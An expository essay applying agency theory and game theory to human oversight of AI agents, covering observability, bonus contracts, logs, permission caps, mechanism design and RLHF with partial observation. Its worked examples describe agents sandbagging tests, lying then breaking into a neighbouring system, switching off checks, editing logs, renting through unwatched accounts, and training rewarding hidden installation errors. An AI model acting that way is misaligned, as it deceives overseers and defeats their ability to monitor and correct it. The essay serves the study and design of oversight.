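# What an AI system and its human overseer can observe of each other in models of delegation

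## Delegation, and what each party may observe

Economists study delegation under the name of agency. In 1973 Stephen A. Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. His examples included employers and employees, and the state and the governed. An AI system that carries out a task for a person also fits this definition. The person is the principal, or overseer, who delegates the task and may check, correct or stop the AI.

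Every mathematical model of an AI system and its human overseer includes assumptions about what each can see of the other. Overseer-side observation is what the overseer sees of the AI's actions and outputs. AI-side observation is what the AI sees of the choices the overseer has actually made. A model can include either kind without the other, and the same two parties, with the same aims, may behave quite differently depending on which it includes.

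A software developer might ask an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to fix a fault in a payment form. The agent proposes a change to three files, which the developer may read line by line, glance at, or accept unread. Real products work roughly like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that several subscription plans would instead start in a mode where the agent works alone for longer stretches.

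### What there is to see

Either party might observe the state of the world, such as where the fault is or what customers' browsers do with the form. It might observe the other's realised choice, the action taken on this occasion. The agent's realised choice is the change it wrote and the commands it ran along the way; the developer's is reading the change or not reading it. A party might also observe the result, such as the tests passing or the form breaking, or the rule behind the other's choice. A rule is a plan for what to do in each situation, possibly with set probabilities ("read anything that touches payments, and one in ten of the rest"). Each party may know the other's preferences well, badly or not at all. For example, the developer may want a quick fix more than tidy code and never have mentioned it.

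Results are a poor measure of one party's choices because both parties affect them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a formal account of delegation in which a corrector reviews some of an agent's outputs, distinguishes the agent's success rate before correction from the quality of the output after correction. Suppose the agent gets 80 of 100 software changes right, and the developer finds and repairs half of the faulty ones. Then 90 of the 100 delivered changes are right, and anyone who sees only that figure will rate the agent too highly. *Minimal Oversight* therefore ties the agent's authority to its success rate before correction.

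### A choice and the rule behind it

Someone who watches the developer read today's change observes a realised choice, but cannot tell from it whether the developer reads every change or only one in ten. Conversely, an agent may know the one-in-ten rule exactly without knowing whether this change is the one the developer reads.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game in which the difference changes the payoffs. A leader picks Up or Down and a follower picks Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

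| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does (1 against 0 if the follower plays Left, 3 against 2 if he plays Right). The follower can work that out, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning a set of rules, one for each party, where neither party can gain by changing only its own rule.

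If the leader instead moves first, and the follower sees her move and knows she can't reverse it, she plays Down, he prefers Right, and she gets 2. She can do better if he sees only the rule by which she chooses. Suppose she commits to playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower knows these probabilities but not which move she drew, so Right is still his better choice, and she averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the two probabilities approach 0.5, her average approaches 2.5. But if he also sees which move she drew, he answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and she averages only about 1.5.

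Commitment is essential here. It means holding oneself to a rule set in advance, even when breaking it would later be to one's advantage. Without commitment, the leader would play Up every time.

The follower would learn a rule mostly by watching. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that in security problems a defender has to choose a patrol every day, while an attacker can watch many of these choices before acting and so estimate the odds. But the attacker can learn the odds only for actions he can tell apart. If a guard has one visible post and two invisible ones, watching shows how often the guard stands at the visible post, but not how the remaining time is split between the other two. The defender therefore can't build a reputation for that split, and will choose whatever gives the best payoff at the time. In Conitzer's example of a game with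 four defender actions, the defender's best payoff is 2 when the attacker can tell none of them apart, 3.5 when he can tell one pair from the other pair, and 6.5 when he can tell all four apart.

An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't do this kind of watching, so it would have to get the rule from its training or instructions.

### An output and what it means

The developer may see the whole change and still learn little from it. Arrow (1984) made this point about human agents in *The Economics of Agency*. A principal may observe an action and still not know whether it was the most appropriate one, because the agent acted on something that only the agent had observed.

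With coding agents, volume makes this worse. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its engineers write that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, so a very attentive user might approve nearly as many. Anthropic was also arguing for fewer prompts. Still, an approval is weak evidence that anybody understood the change.

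Better records solve part of the problem. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary logs record each action correctly but often don't show which actions belonged to the same delegated task. It proposes a gateway that labels every tool call with its delegation as the call happens. An overseer can then reconstruct everything the agent did under one instruction, but not why, because an action that an attacker slipped in carries the same label as one the user wanted.

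Somebody also has to read the records. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its principal reviews every action, she gives up most of what she gained by delegating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. An overseer's tools can therefore show actions that the overseer never looks at, but models in which the overseer observes the AI's actions usually assume that the overseer does look at them.

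### Order of play, and knowing what the other sees

In game theory, whether two moves are simultaneous depends on what each player knows when deciding, not on when each one acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the firms are playing a simultaneous game. Likewise, suppose the developer decides on Monday to read whatever arrives on Friday, and the agent, which cannot see that decision, writes its change on Wednesday. The agent is in the same position as if both had decided at the same instant, because it can respond only to what the developer is likely to do.

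The leader in Conitzer's first game therefore gains nothing from moving first if the follower can't see her move. If he were going to play Right, she would prefer to play Up and get 3. He knows this, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. Announcing "Down" doesn't help her either unless the announcement binds her.

The outcome also depends on whether each party knows what the other sees. Suppose the leader plays Down because she believes the follower is watching, but he isn't. He expects Up and plays Left, so she gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. If she thinks he will see her move with probability *p*, and expects him to play Left when he doesn't, Down gives her an expected payoff of 2*p*, while Up gives her a certain 1. She should play Down only when *p* is above one half. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, includes this uncertainty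 in the game itself, because in real security work it is hard to determine whether the follower can observe the leader's rule at all.

Knowledge about knowledge can have further levels. In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing them separately or together. Either way, both men know she is coming, but only the joint email lets each know that the other knows. Each separate email is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one party sees. The joint email is a public signal, which both see and know that both see. Philosophers and economists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Stephen Schiffer, Robert Aumann and Gilbert Harman defined the concept independently in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

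In the coding agent example, a review flag that both the agent and the developer can see is public. If the agent instead learns the developer's choice from a log she doesn't know it can open, it has the same information, but she will plan as though it can't see her choice.

### The four cases

Each party may or may not see the other's choice, which gives four possible arrangements. Here, a party "sees" the other's choice if it learns what the other actually chose in time to act on it.

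| Who sees the other's choice | Everyday instance |
|---|---|
| Both | A driving instructor and a learner share a car with two sets of pedals |
| Only the overseer | A restaurant owner sends in a mystery diner, and the waiters serve the table without knowing |
| Only the AI (or other delegate) | A plumber watches the householder leave for the day, then works alone |
| Neither | A parent and a teenager, phones dead, each decide on the way home whether to buy the milk |

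The two directions of observation are not always independent. Sometimes the overseer's choice is whether to look, and if she decides not to, she doesn't observe the agent on that occasion. A developer who accepts a change without reading it is in the householder's position for that change if the agent can tell that she didn't read it, and in the parent's if it can't.

### Hidden action and hidden information

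Arrow sorted the principal's difficulties into two types. One is hidden action, in which the agent does something the principal does not see, though the principal may see some result. Effort is the usual example. A patient cannot check whether a physician was as diligent as possible, and shareholders cannot follow management's decisions in detail. The action must also affect the outcome without fully determining it, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result.

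In the coding case, a result may reveal little about how carefully a change was tested. For example, suppose a carefully tested change fails in use 5% of the time and a carelessly tested one 20%, and the developer initially thinks care and carelessness equally likely. She should raise her estimate of the chance of carelessness to 80% after a failure, but lower it only to about 46% after a success.

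Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows, such as its preferences, its abilities or the state of the world. For example, the agent may have found, while reading the code, that the fault comes from an outdated library the developer has never heard of. Arrow's economic example is a factory manager in a planned economy who knows the factory's capacity and has reason to understate it, since a lower estimate brings an easier target.

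CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, extends hidden action to things that a principal can see but could not prove to a court. This extension matters for contracts and for the incentive pay that economists propose as a remedy. It doesn't matter for a developer who can reject a change without going to court.

Economists define hidden action and hidden information as things the principal cannot observe, but the agent can face both too. An overseer's unannounced decision to check is a hidden action to the AI, and what the overseer really wants is hidden information.

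Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work on always-present personal assistants, describes a "reciprocal asymmetry" between an assistant and its user. The assistant has no direct access to the user's fatigue, stress or attention. It estimates them from typing, tone of voice or wearable sensors, which are ambiguous, since a slow reply may mean tiredness, disagreement, confusion or absence. The user cannot directly inspect the assistant's active commitments, uncertainty, intermediate plans or the work of its sub-agents, and must infer them from logs, explanations and outcomes. A log may show that the assistant sent a message but not why sending it seemed appropriate. Ferreira adds that software can keep far more detailed records than people do, and that research into models' internal computations may narrow the gap further without closing it.

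This asymmetry concerns inner conditions, so it is mostly about hidden information. The choices a party has made are easier to reveal. The agent can learn from a log that the developer opened the file, but not whether she was concentrating.

### Conflicting and shared payoffs

Whether a party would want to hide a choice depends on the parties' goals. CORE Econ defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which one party can gain more only if another does less well. The opposite case is a model with shared payoffs, where every outcome is worth the same to both parties. Assistance games are shared-payoff models of a human and an AI in which the AI is unsure what the human values.

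Observation matters even when the parties share a payoff. Suppose the family with the dead phones gets a payoff of 1 for one carton of milk, 0.5 for two and 0 for none. If each person tosses a coin over whether to stop at the shop, they average 0.625. If the teenager always buys and the parent never does, they get 1 every time. Those two rules form an optimal policy pair, meaning that no other pair has a higher expected shared payoff. Nobody is hiding anything or has any reason to. When they toss coins, they sometimes end up with no milk or an extra carton only because neither can see what the other did and they didn't agree on a rule beforehand.

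Baum and colleagues think that economists' vocabulary of delegation carries over to AI agents but that the assumption of divergent interests does not. They speak instead of misalignment and of behaviour that drifts from what the principal specified. Their objection has less force against the mathematics than it may seem to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a "choice" in game theory implies no deliberation, only that another action was available, and the theory applies to anything that tends to select what serves its purposes. If training has left a coding agent favouring changes that pass the tests over changes that work, the agent can count as a player with its own payoffs, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. The objection is stronger where behaviour is merely erratic, because an erratic agent may not respond at all to the chance of a check, and an equilibrium calculation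 would then predict its behaviour poorly.

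## When the overseer cannot see the AI's action

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) contains the model of hidden action from which most later work starts. The agent's action, which the principal cannot see, combines with chance to produce an output that both parties see. Before the agent acts, the principal commits to a rule s(x) that sets the agent's pay for each possible output x. The principal chooses this rule knowing that the agent will take whatever action suits it best under the rule. The rule must also let the agent expect to do at least as well as it would by turning the job down.

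Holmström's agent dislikes effort and also dislikes risk. A principal who could see the action would pay a flat amount for the right one and bear the bad luck herself. Because she can't, pay has to vary with output, and the agent has to carry risk that it would be cheaper for her to carry. If the principal doesn't mind risk, the best rule satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x; a)/f(x; a)

Here u is the value the agent puts on money, f(x; a) is the probability of output x under action a, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes as the agent works a little harder. The constant λ is just high enough for the agent to take the job, and μ is just high enough to make the agent work. Since u′ falls as pay rises, the agent earns more for outputs that extra effort makes more likely. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how much an output is worth to the principal, so the agent earns little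 extra for a valuable result that is mostly luck.

### A bonus for success

In a smaller numerical example of this cost, the agent is indifferent to risk, but its pay cannot be negative. Taking care costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Success is worth 10 to the overseer.

If the overseer can see whether the agent took care, she pays it 1 for care and nothing otherwise. She then keeps 8 − 1 = 7 on average, compared with 4 if the agent is careless and she pays it nothing.

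If she sees only success, she has to offer a bonus *b* for it. A careful agent expects 0.8*b* − 1 and a careless one 0.4*b*, so care is worthwhile to the agent once *b* reaches 2.5. Her expected pay is then 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, twice what care costs, and she keeps 6. (The agent has to see the success too. Otherwise she could deny it and save the bonus.)

Now suppose the overseer also sees a log of the agent's work. The log is clean with probability 0.9 if the agent takes care and 0.3 if it doesn't, independently of whether the task succeeds. The overseer can choose to pay the bonus only when the task succeeds and the log is clean. The probability of both is 0.72 with care and 0.12 without, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At that minimum, the expected payment falls to 1.2.

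| The overseer pays for | Chance with care | Chance without care | Payment | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care itself | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| A clean log | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Success with a clean log | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 1.20 |

In this example, if the rewarded event is *R* times as likely with care as without it, expected pay is *R*/(*R* − 1). Rewarding success alone gives an *R* of 2 and expected pay of 2, while rewarding success with a clean log gives an *R* of 6 and expected pay of 1.2. As *R* grows, expected pay falls toward 1, the amount the overseer would pay if care were directly visible.

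So far the agent has gained what the overseer has lost, so their combined payoff has not fallen. It does fall on some less valuable tasks. Care adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so it is worth its cost of 1 whenever success is worth more than 2.5. An overseer who sees only success will pay for care only when success is worth more than 5. Between those values she accepts careless work, even though care would be worth its cost. With the log, she will pay for care whenever success is worth more than 3.

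### Which evidence is worth having

A record of customer complaints, in place of the work log, would not help her if complaints depend only on whether the payment form works. Suppose the chance of a week without complaints is 0.95 if the form works and 0.2 if it is broken. Such weeks are more common after careful work (0.80 against 0.50), but the chance that the form works and nobody complains is 0.76 with care and 0.38 without it. The ratio is still 2, and expected pay is still 2.

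The general result, which economists call the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal y improves the contract exactly when it carries information about the action a that the output x does not. In Holmström's terms, the signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) · h(x; a), because the action then affects only the factor h, which does not depend on y. Otherwise the signal has some value, however noisy it is.

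The principle assumes that the agent cannot alter the signal. If the agent can edit the log and always produce a clean one, the log will be clean whether or not the agent takes care, and expected pay goes back to 2.

### Choosing the model unseen

An agent built on language models may choose which model does the work as well as how much effort to put in, and a customer who receives only the finished answer can't tell which model it used. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) adds this choice to the hidden-action model. The customer pays the agent a share α of the output's quality. The agent picks a cheap or a capable model, decides how many tokens (fragments of text) the model will generate, and pays for them.

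Quality rises with the number of tokens x and levels off, following q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's accuracy ceiling and k sets how fast quality approaches it. The agent buys tokens until the last one costs as much as the agent's share, α, of the quality it adds. This gives x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk) and c is the price of a token. If α is below τ, the agent buys none. A larger share makes the capable model's extra quality worth more to the agent, so for many pairs of models the agent uses the cheap model below a certain share and the capable one above it.

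Sreenivas and Larson fitted such curves to six small open models on 2,962 mathematics problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, adding an initial stretch of tokens that produce no correct answers. A learning algorithm then played the agent for 2,000 rounds. In each round, it received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token budgets, and earned its share of the accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of tokens. With two Llama models on the mathematics problems, the theory predicted that the agent would switch models at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.409. Across the ten tests with a predicted switch, the largest gap between the predicted and learned switch points was about 16%. In the other four tests, the agent always used the same model, as predicted. A second algorithm, playing the customer against the trained agent, settled on a share close to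 the theoretical best.

The fitted curves can also be used to estimate how much the customer loses because she cannot see which model the agent chooses. If she could insist on the larger Llama model, she would offer a share of about 0.23 and keep about 49 points of accuracy out of 100. When the agent chooses, she has to offer about 0.37 to get the larger model, and she keeps about 45 points.

This is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how AI agents respond to pay. The learning algorithm's inputs came from the theory's own formula, Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the token prices to produce a switch, and every question had a known correct answer. They also had three larger language models play the agent for 220 rounds each, without showing them the theory. All three chose the capable model more often as the share rose, but two chose it too often at low shares, and all three bought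 fewer tokens than would have maximized their pay.

### Reconstructing actions from logs

The log in the bonus example recorded work on one task, but an agent's logs usually mix several. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* gives an example in which one user's agent produces five events within a short time: it reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each event has its own trace, an identifier that normally links a request to the calls it sets off. Grouping the events by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five, and the log is consistent with all three groupings.

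The general proof is short. Take any set of logged events and two delegations, and divide the events between the delegations in two different ways. If the log records nothing about delegation, it is the same in both cases, so nobody can work back from it to the right division. (A six-event counterexample in the paper fails as printed, because its two ways of dividing the events turn out to be identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

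Besides a lasting delegation identifier on every event, the paper sets three requirements for reconstruction:

- The log keeps authority separate from causation, since one delegation can cover calls that did not trigger one another.
- When an agent passes part of the job to another agent, the log links the new delegation to its parent.
- Different tools use a common vocabulary for actions such as reading, writing and sharing.

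If a log has to serve as evidence, the system must also tie each identifier to an authenticated user, so that a compromised component can't record its actions under someone else's task.

In a simulation, grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when the agent read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when it retried often. Attaching identifiers as each action happens makes recovery complete by design, but only for actions that pass through the recording gateway, as about 80% of calls did in the simulation. If an agent reaches a tool another way, the log won't record the call, and an overseer can at best notice that an expected tool shows no activity.

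Poor attribution makes a log less useful, as the informativeness principle implies. Suppose that half the time the overseer in the bonus example looks at entries from some other task, which are clean with probability 0.6 whatever her agent did. She then sees a clean log with probability 0.75 if the agent takes care and 0.45 if it does not. Paying a bonus for success with a clean log now costs her 1.43 on average instead of 1.2.

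### Limits in place of pay

The model in Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) has no payments. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent, which has information she lacks, picks one.

Suppose a coding agent decides how much computing capacity to rent for a job. The amount the job needs, called the state, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent learns it. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount rented and the amount needed. The agent prefers to rent 0.2 more than the job needs, so its bias is 0.2.

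If she lets the agent choose freely, it always rents 0.2 too much and she loses 0.2² = 0.04. If she doesn't delegate and rents 0.5 every time, her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a cap of 0.8, the agent still rents 0.2 too much when the need is below 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to her average loss. When the need is above 0.6, it rents exactly 0.8, which adds about 0.005. Her average loss with the cap is therefore about 0.029, lower than with free choice or no delegation.

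The best cap is 0.8 because the cap binds when the need is between 0.6 and 1, and the average need in that range is 0.8. For a bias of *b* up to one half, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At a bias of one half, the loss is 0.083 and she no longer gains anything by delegating.

The overseer can enforce a cap without learning how much capacity the job needed. But either she must see how much the agent rented, so that she can punish it for exceeding the cap, or the rental account must block orders above the cap. If the agent can rent through a second account that nobody watches, it will rent 0.2 too much every time and her loss will return to 0.04.

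### Agents that can hide what they can do

In the capacity example, the overseer knows the agent's bias and what the agent can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops both assumptions. In that paper, the agent has a private type, which consists of its available actions, preferences, beliefs and quality of information.

The overseer first commits to a mechanism. The agent then makes a report, and the mechanism returns a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards. Afterwards the agent receives private information about the state and acts. The report can be a statement, a score on an evaluation, a proposed action submitted for approval, or a record of conduct during a trial period.

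An agent can understate its ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't overstate its ability by passing a test that is beyond it. Whether this helps the overseer depends on whether the more capable or the less capable agents have the larger bias.

In the capacity example, suppose that half the agents are weak and half are strong. Weak agents can rent at most 0.75 and have a bias of 0.1. Strong agents can rent up to 1 and have a bias of 0.4. An overseer who could tell them apart would cap the strong agents at 0.6 and let the weak ones rent up to 0.75, for an average loss of 0.043. But if she relied on the test to tell them apart, a strong agent would fail it deliberately to get the looser cap. If she can only set caps, the test is therefore useless to her, and her best option is a single cap of about 0.71 for everyone, which gives an average loss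 of 0.047.

If weak agents instead have a bias of 0.4 and strong agents 0.1, the overseer would like to cap weak agents at 0.6 and strong agents at 0.9. A strong agent has no reason to pose as weak, and a weak agent that would like the looser cap can't pass the test, so she does as well as if she could see every agent's type.

The overseer has no such test when every agent has the same abilities. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, her best single cap is about 0.78, and she loses 0.033. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under a condition this example meets, no menu of permissions does better than one cap, because the more biased agents would choose whichever option was looser. If she could learn the bias another way, such as by inspecting the model's internals, she would set a cap of 0.9 for the less biased agent and 0.7 for the more biased one, and lose 0.031.

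### Honesty and obedience together

The agent acts after it reports, so it can both lie and disobey. Rewards that deter lying alone and disobeying alone may not deter the two together. Suppose a strong agent can do routine work, do advanced work, or break into a neighbouring system. It values the break-in at 3 and values the work only for the rewards. If it reports itself strong, it earns 2 for advanced work and 1 for routine work, and the overseer blocks its route to the neighbouring system. If it reports itself weak, it earns 1 for routine work, and the overseer leaves the route open because a weak agent couldn't break in. The strong agent therefore gets 2 if it reports truthfully and does the advanced work, 1 if it only lies or only disobeys, and 3 if it reports itself weak and breaks in.

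A strong agent gets 2 if it reports honestly and obeys. If it reports honestly but disobeys, it gets at most 1, from routine work. If it lies and then does what the overseer recommends to weak agents, it also gets 1. But if it lies and then breaks in, it gets 3. Blocking the route after either report fixes this, and a weak agent loses nothing because it could never have used the route. Bergemann and colleagues rule out this kind of gain in their definition of a workable mechanism, which requires honest reporting followed by obedience to be at least as good for the agent as any report it can support followed by any action it can take.

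In some models of delegation, the agent's rewards can depend on the report, the action taken and the state. Someone or something must then detect the action the agent actually took, even if it had no permission to take it. How much a reward schedule can achieve therefore depends on what the overseer can measure.

| What she measures of the action | She does not measure the state | She measures the state exactly |
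|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs about the state, but can't separate agents by preference or ability |
| Broad categories | All actions in a category earn the same | Category rewards can vary with the state |
| The exact action | One schedule has to serve every state, as with the caps | She can obtain her best outcome |

Bergemann and colleagues model a prohibition by giving the prohibited action a reward of minus infinity. In practice, this means either that the action is certain to be detected and carries an overwhelming penalty, or that a technical block prevents it.

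### A hidden action after the report

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, keeps the private types and the one-sided claims but lets the action stay hidden. The action and the state together determine only the probabilities of a public outcome. Rewards depend on that outcome, the report and the mechanism's response. They don't depend directly on the action unless the outcome reveals it. The relationship also continues over many periods, so an outcome in one period can change later rewards and permissions.

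The designer again has to ensure honesty and obedience together. To test whether a false report would benefit the agent, the designer has to work out the best hidden action the agent could take after it, including the effect on later periods. Tian shows that finding out which action is right and getting the agent to take it remain separate problems. Even if the overseer knew the agent's type fully, she would still have to induce the right action, as in the bonus example, and being able to dictate the action would not tell her which one was right.

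Tian also separates capability, the set of actions the agent can carry out, from authorization, the set the mechanism permits. The agent picks from the actions in both sets. Authorization gives the overseer a means of control that doesn't depend on seeing what the agent did, and can partly make up for missing observation.

The bonus for success stops working if the overseer judges success by an automatic check that the agent can switch off. With the check off, the task always appears to succeed, and the agent loses nothing by switching it off. It then expects *b*, while a careful agent expects 0.8*b* − 1, so no bonus of any size will induce care. If the overseer removes the agent's permission to change the check, only care and carelessness are left, and a bonus of 2.5 works again, even though she still hasn't seen what the agent did. She still needs the bonus because careful and careless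 work use exactly the same files and commands. Permissions can remove actions that need separate access, but the overseer has to discourage the rest by basing rewards on results.

Future permissions can also serve as the reward. If success earns the agent wider access later, and the agent values that access at 2.5 or more, it will take care without any other bonus. The overseer must then be willing to give wider access to an agent whose work she has judged only by its results.

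### Rewards that cost nothing to give

In the bonus example, the overseer wants a log because it cuts the amount she expects to pay from 2 to 1.2. That reason disappears if the reward is only a number in a training process. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents may be free and unbounded, and Tian's model allows for this by treating the cost of a reward as a separate quantity, which equals the reward only when the reward is money. A free bonus of 250 costs the overseer no more than one of 2.5, so she can reward success alone, get careful work every time and keep the full 8, even though she cannot see the AI's action.

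Bergemann and colleagues obtain a much stronger result when rewards are free and there are several agents. If an agent's beliefs about the other agents differ for each type it might have, the designer can score its report against theirs and implement any outcome. They present this as a benchmark, and it relies on strong assumptions about what the agents believe about one another.

The informativeness principle still applies, because free rewards make weak evidence as good as strong evidence but can't replace missing evidence. Suppose the agent could copy customer data to an outside server while it fixes the form, and the form works with probability 0.8 either way. No bonus for a working form will discourage the copying, whether the bonus is 2.5 or 250. The overseer needs a record of outgoing traffic or a block on it.

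Free rewards may also have an upper limit. If the training process can't give more than 2, it can induce careful work only by using the log, because a bonus for success alone would have to be 2.5, while a bonus for success with a clean log has to be only 1.67.

Training also finds the better behaviour by trial, and better evidence reduces the number of trials it needs. The number needed to tell two average rewards apart is roughly proportional to the sum of the rewards' variances divided by the square of the difference between their averages. This ratio is 2.5 when rewarding success alone and about 0.85 when rewarding success with a clean log, so using the log cuts the number of trials to about a third. Multiplying every reward by ten changes neither ratio.

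A training reward may not work like pay. In these models the agent adds the reward to whatever else it values and then chooses. Training instead changes the system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common, and the finished system may receive no rewards when it is at work. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this, noting that selection can produce the same pattern without any strategic understanding, because developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, while systems whose misconduct goes undetected survive. This selection requires no payment, so results about the cost of pay have little bearing on it, but results about which actions the evidence can tell apart still apply.

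Results about pay apply most directly where money changes hands, as when a firm sells the work of an AI agent and pays for its tokens. Sreenivas and Larson treat such a firm as the agent. They show that if the firm could pay a fee up front and keep the whole value of the output, it would choose the efficient AI model and the efficient number of tokens, and the customer would lose nothing by not seeing these choices. They add that few real contracts could work this way.

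Free rewards can do harm when the agent can manipulate the evidence. If the overseer leaves the agent able to switch off the check, the agent gains 0.2*b* + 1 more by switching it off than by working carefully, where *b* is the bonus. That difference is 1.5 when the bonus is 2.5 and 51 when it is 250. An overseer who had to pay the bonus in money would have a reason to keep it small, but one who trains an AI on feedback about the part of its work she can see does not.

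## When the overseer rewards what it can see

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A human rater compares two of the model's attempts at a task and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to estimate how highly the rater would score any attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that the rater sees everything the model did, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

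In an early robotics experiment, a simulated hand had to grasp a ball, and raters judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so the raters approved. As Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, their approval still showed that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. The algorithm, however, treated it as approval for placing the hand in front of the ball.

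### What the rater's choices reveal

Call everything that happens in one attempt a run, and let G(s) be what run s is really worth to the rater. She sees only an observation o of the run, such as a log. Lang and colleagues suppose that she gives each run that might lie behind o a probability B(s | o), and scores the observation by the average of G under those probabilities. Offered two observations, she prefers o to o′ with probability

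1/(1 + exp(−β[score(o) − score(o′)]))

where β measures how consistently she picks the higher score. If β is 1 and one log scores 2 points more than another, she picks it 88% of the time. With enough comparisons the algorithm can therefore recover the gaps between her scores. But if it assumes that she saw everything, it treats the score of a log as the value of the run behind it. Training then finds the rule with the highest average score, J_obs, when she wants the one with the highest average value, J.

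Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the rule that training finds with the best rule. The trained rule shows deceptive inflation if, on average, the rater overestimates its runs by more than she does the best rule's and gives them a higher score. It shows overjustification if, on average, she underestimates its runs by less than she does the best rule's but their true value is lower. (Runs that she scores too low count as zero overestimation, and runs that she scores too high count as zero underestimation.) Deceptive inflation requires no intent, only false beliefs in the rater that raise the score. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, which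 leaves the advisor better informed but wastes most of the meeting.

The theorem applies when a given run always produces the same observation. Suppose the highest-scoring rule has a higher score but a lower value than the most valuable rule. Then, compared with the most valuable rule, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any rule, average score minus average value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for the highest-scoring rule, so that rule must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with the higher score is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower value is overjustification.

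### A silent installation log

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The driver earns 1 point, a working CUDA installation earns another 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A success then still appears in the log, but a failure does not. Because the rater dislikes this, a hidden failure loses 6 points.

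If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure. The table uses two settings from the paper's experiments.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Value (50% chance of success) | Score (suspicion 0.5) | Value (10% chance of success) | Score (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
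| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and log any errors. But the rater gives a logged failure a total of −4 and a silent log only −2, because she thinks a silent log is as likely to mean that the agent stopped without trying as that it hid a failure. Hiding errors therefore scores 4.5 on average, against 3.5 for logging them, so RLHF selects hiding. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 on average. If she put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, a silent log would score worse than a logged failure, and RLHF would select logging.

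Suspicion doesn't always help. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver. But a rater with a suspicion of 0.9 scores the resulting silent log at −4.4, so the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right rule, because stopping always produces the silent log, whereas trying with errors hidden produces the same log at worst and sometimes a visible success.

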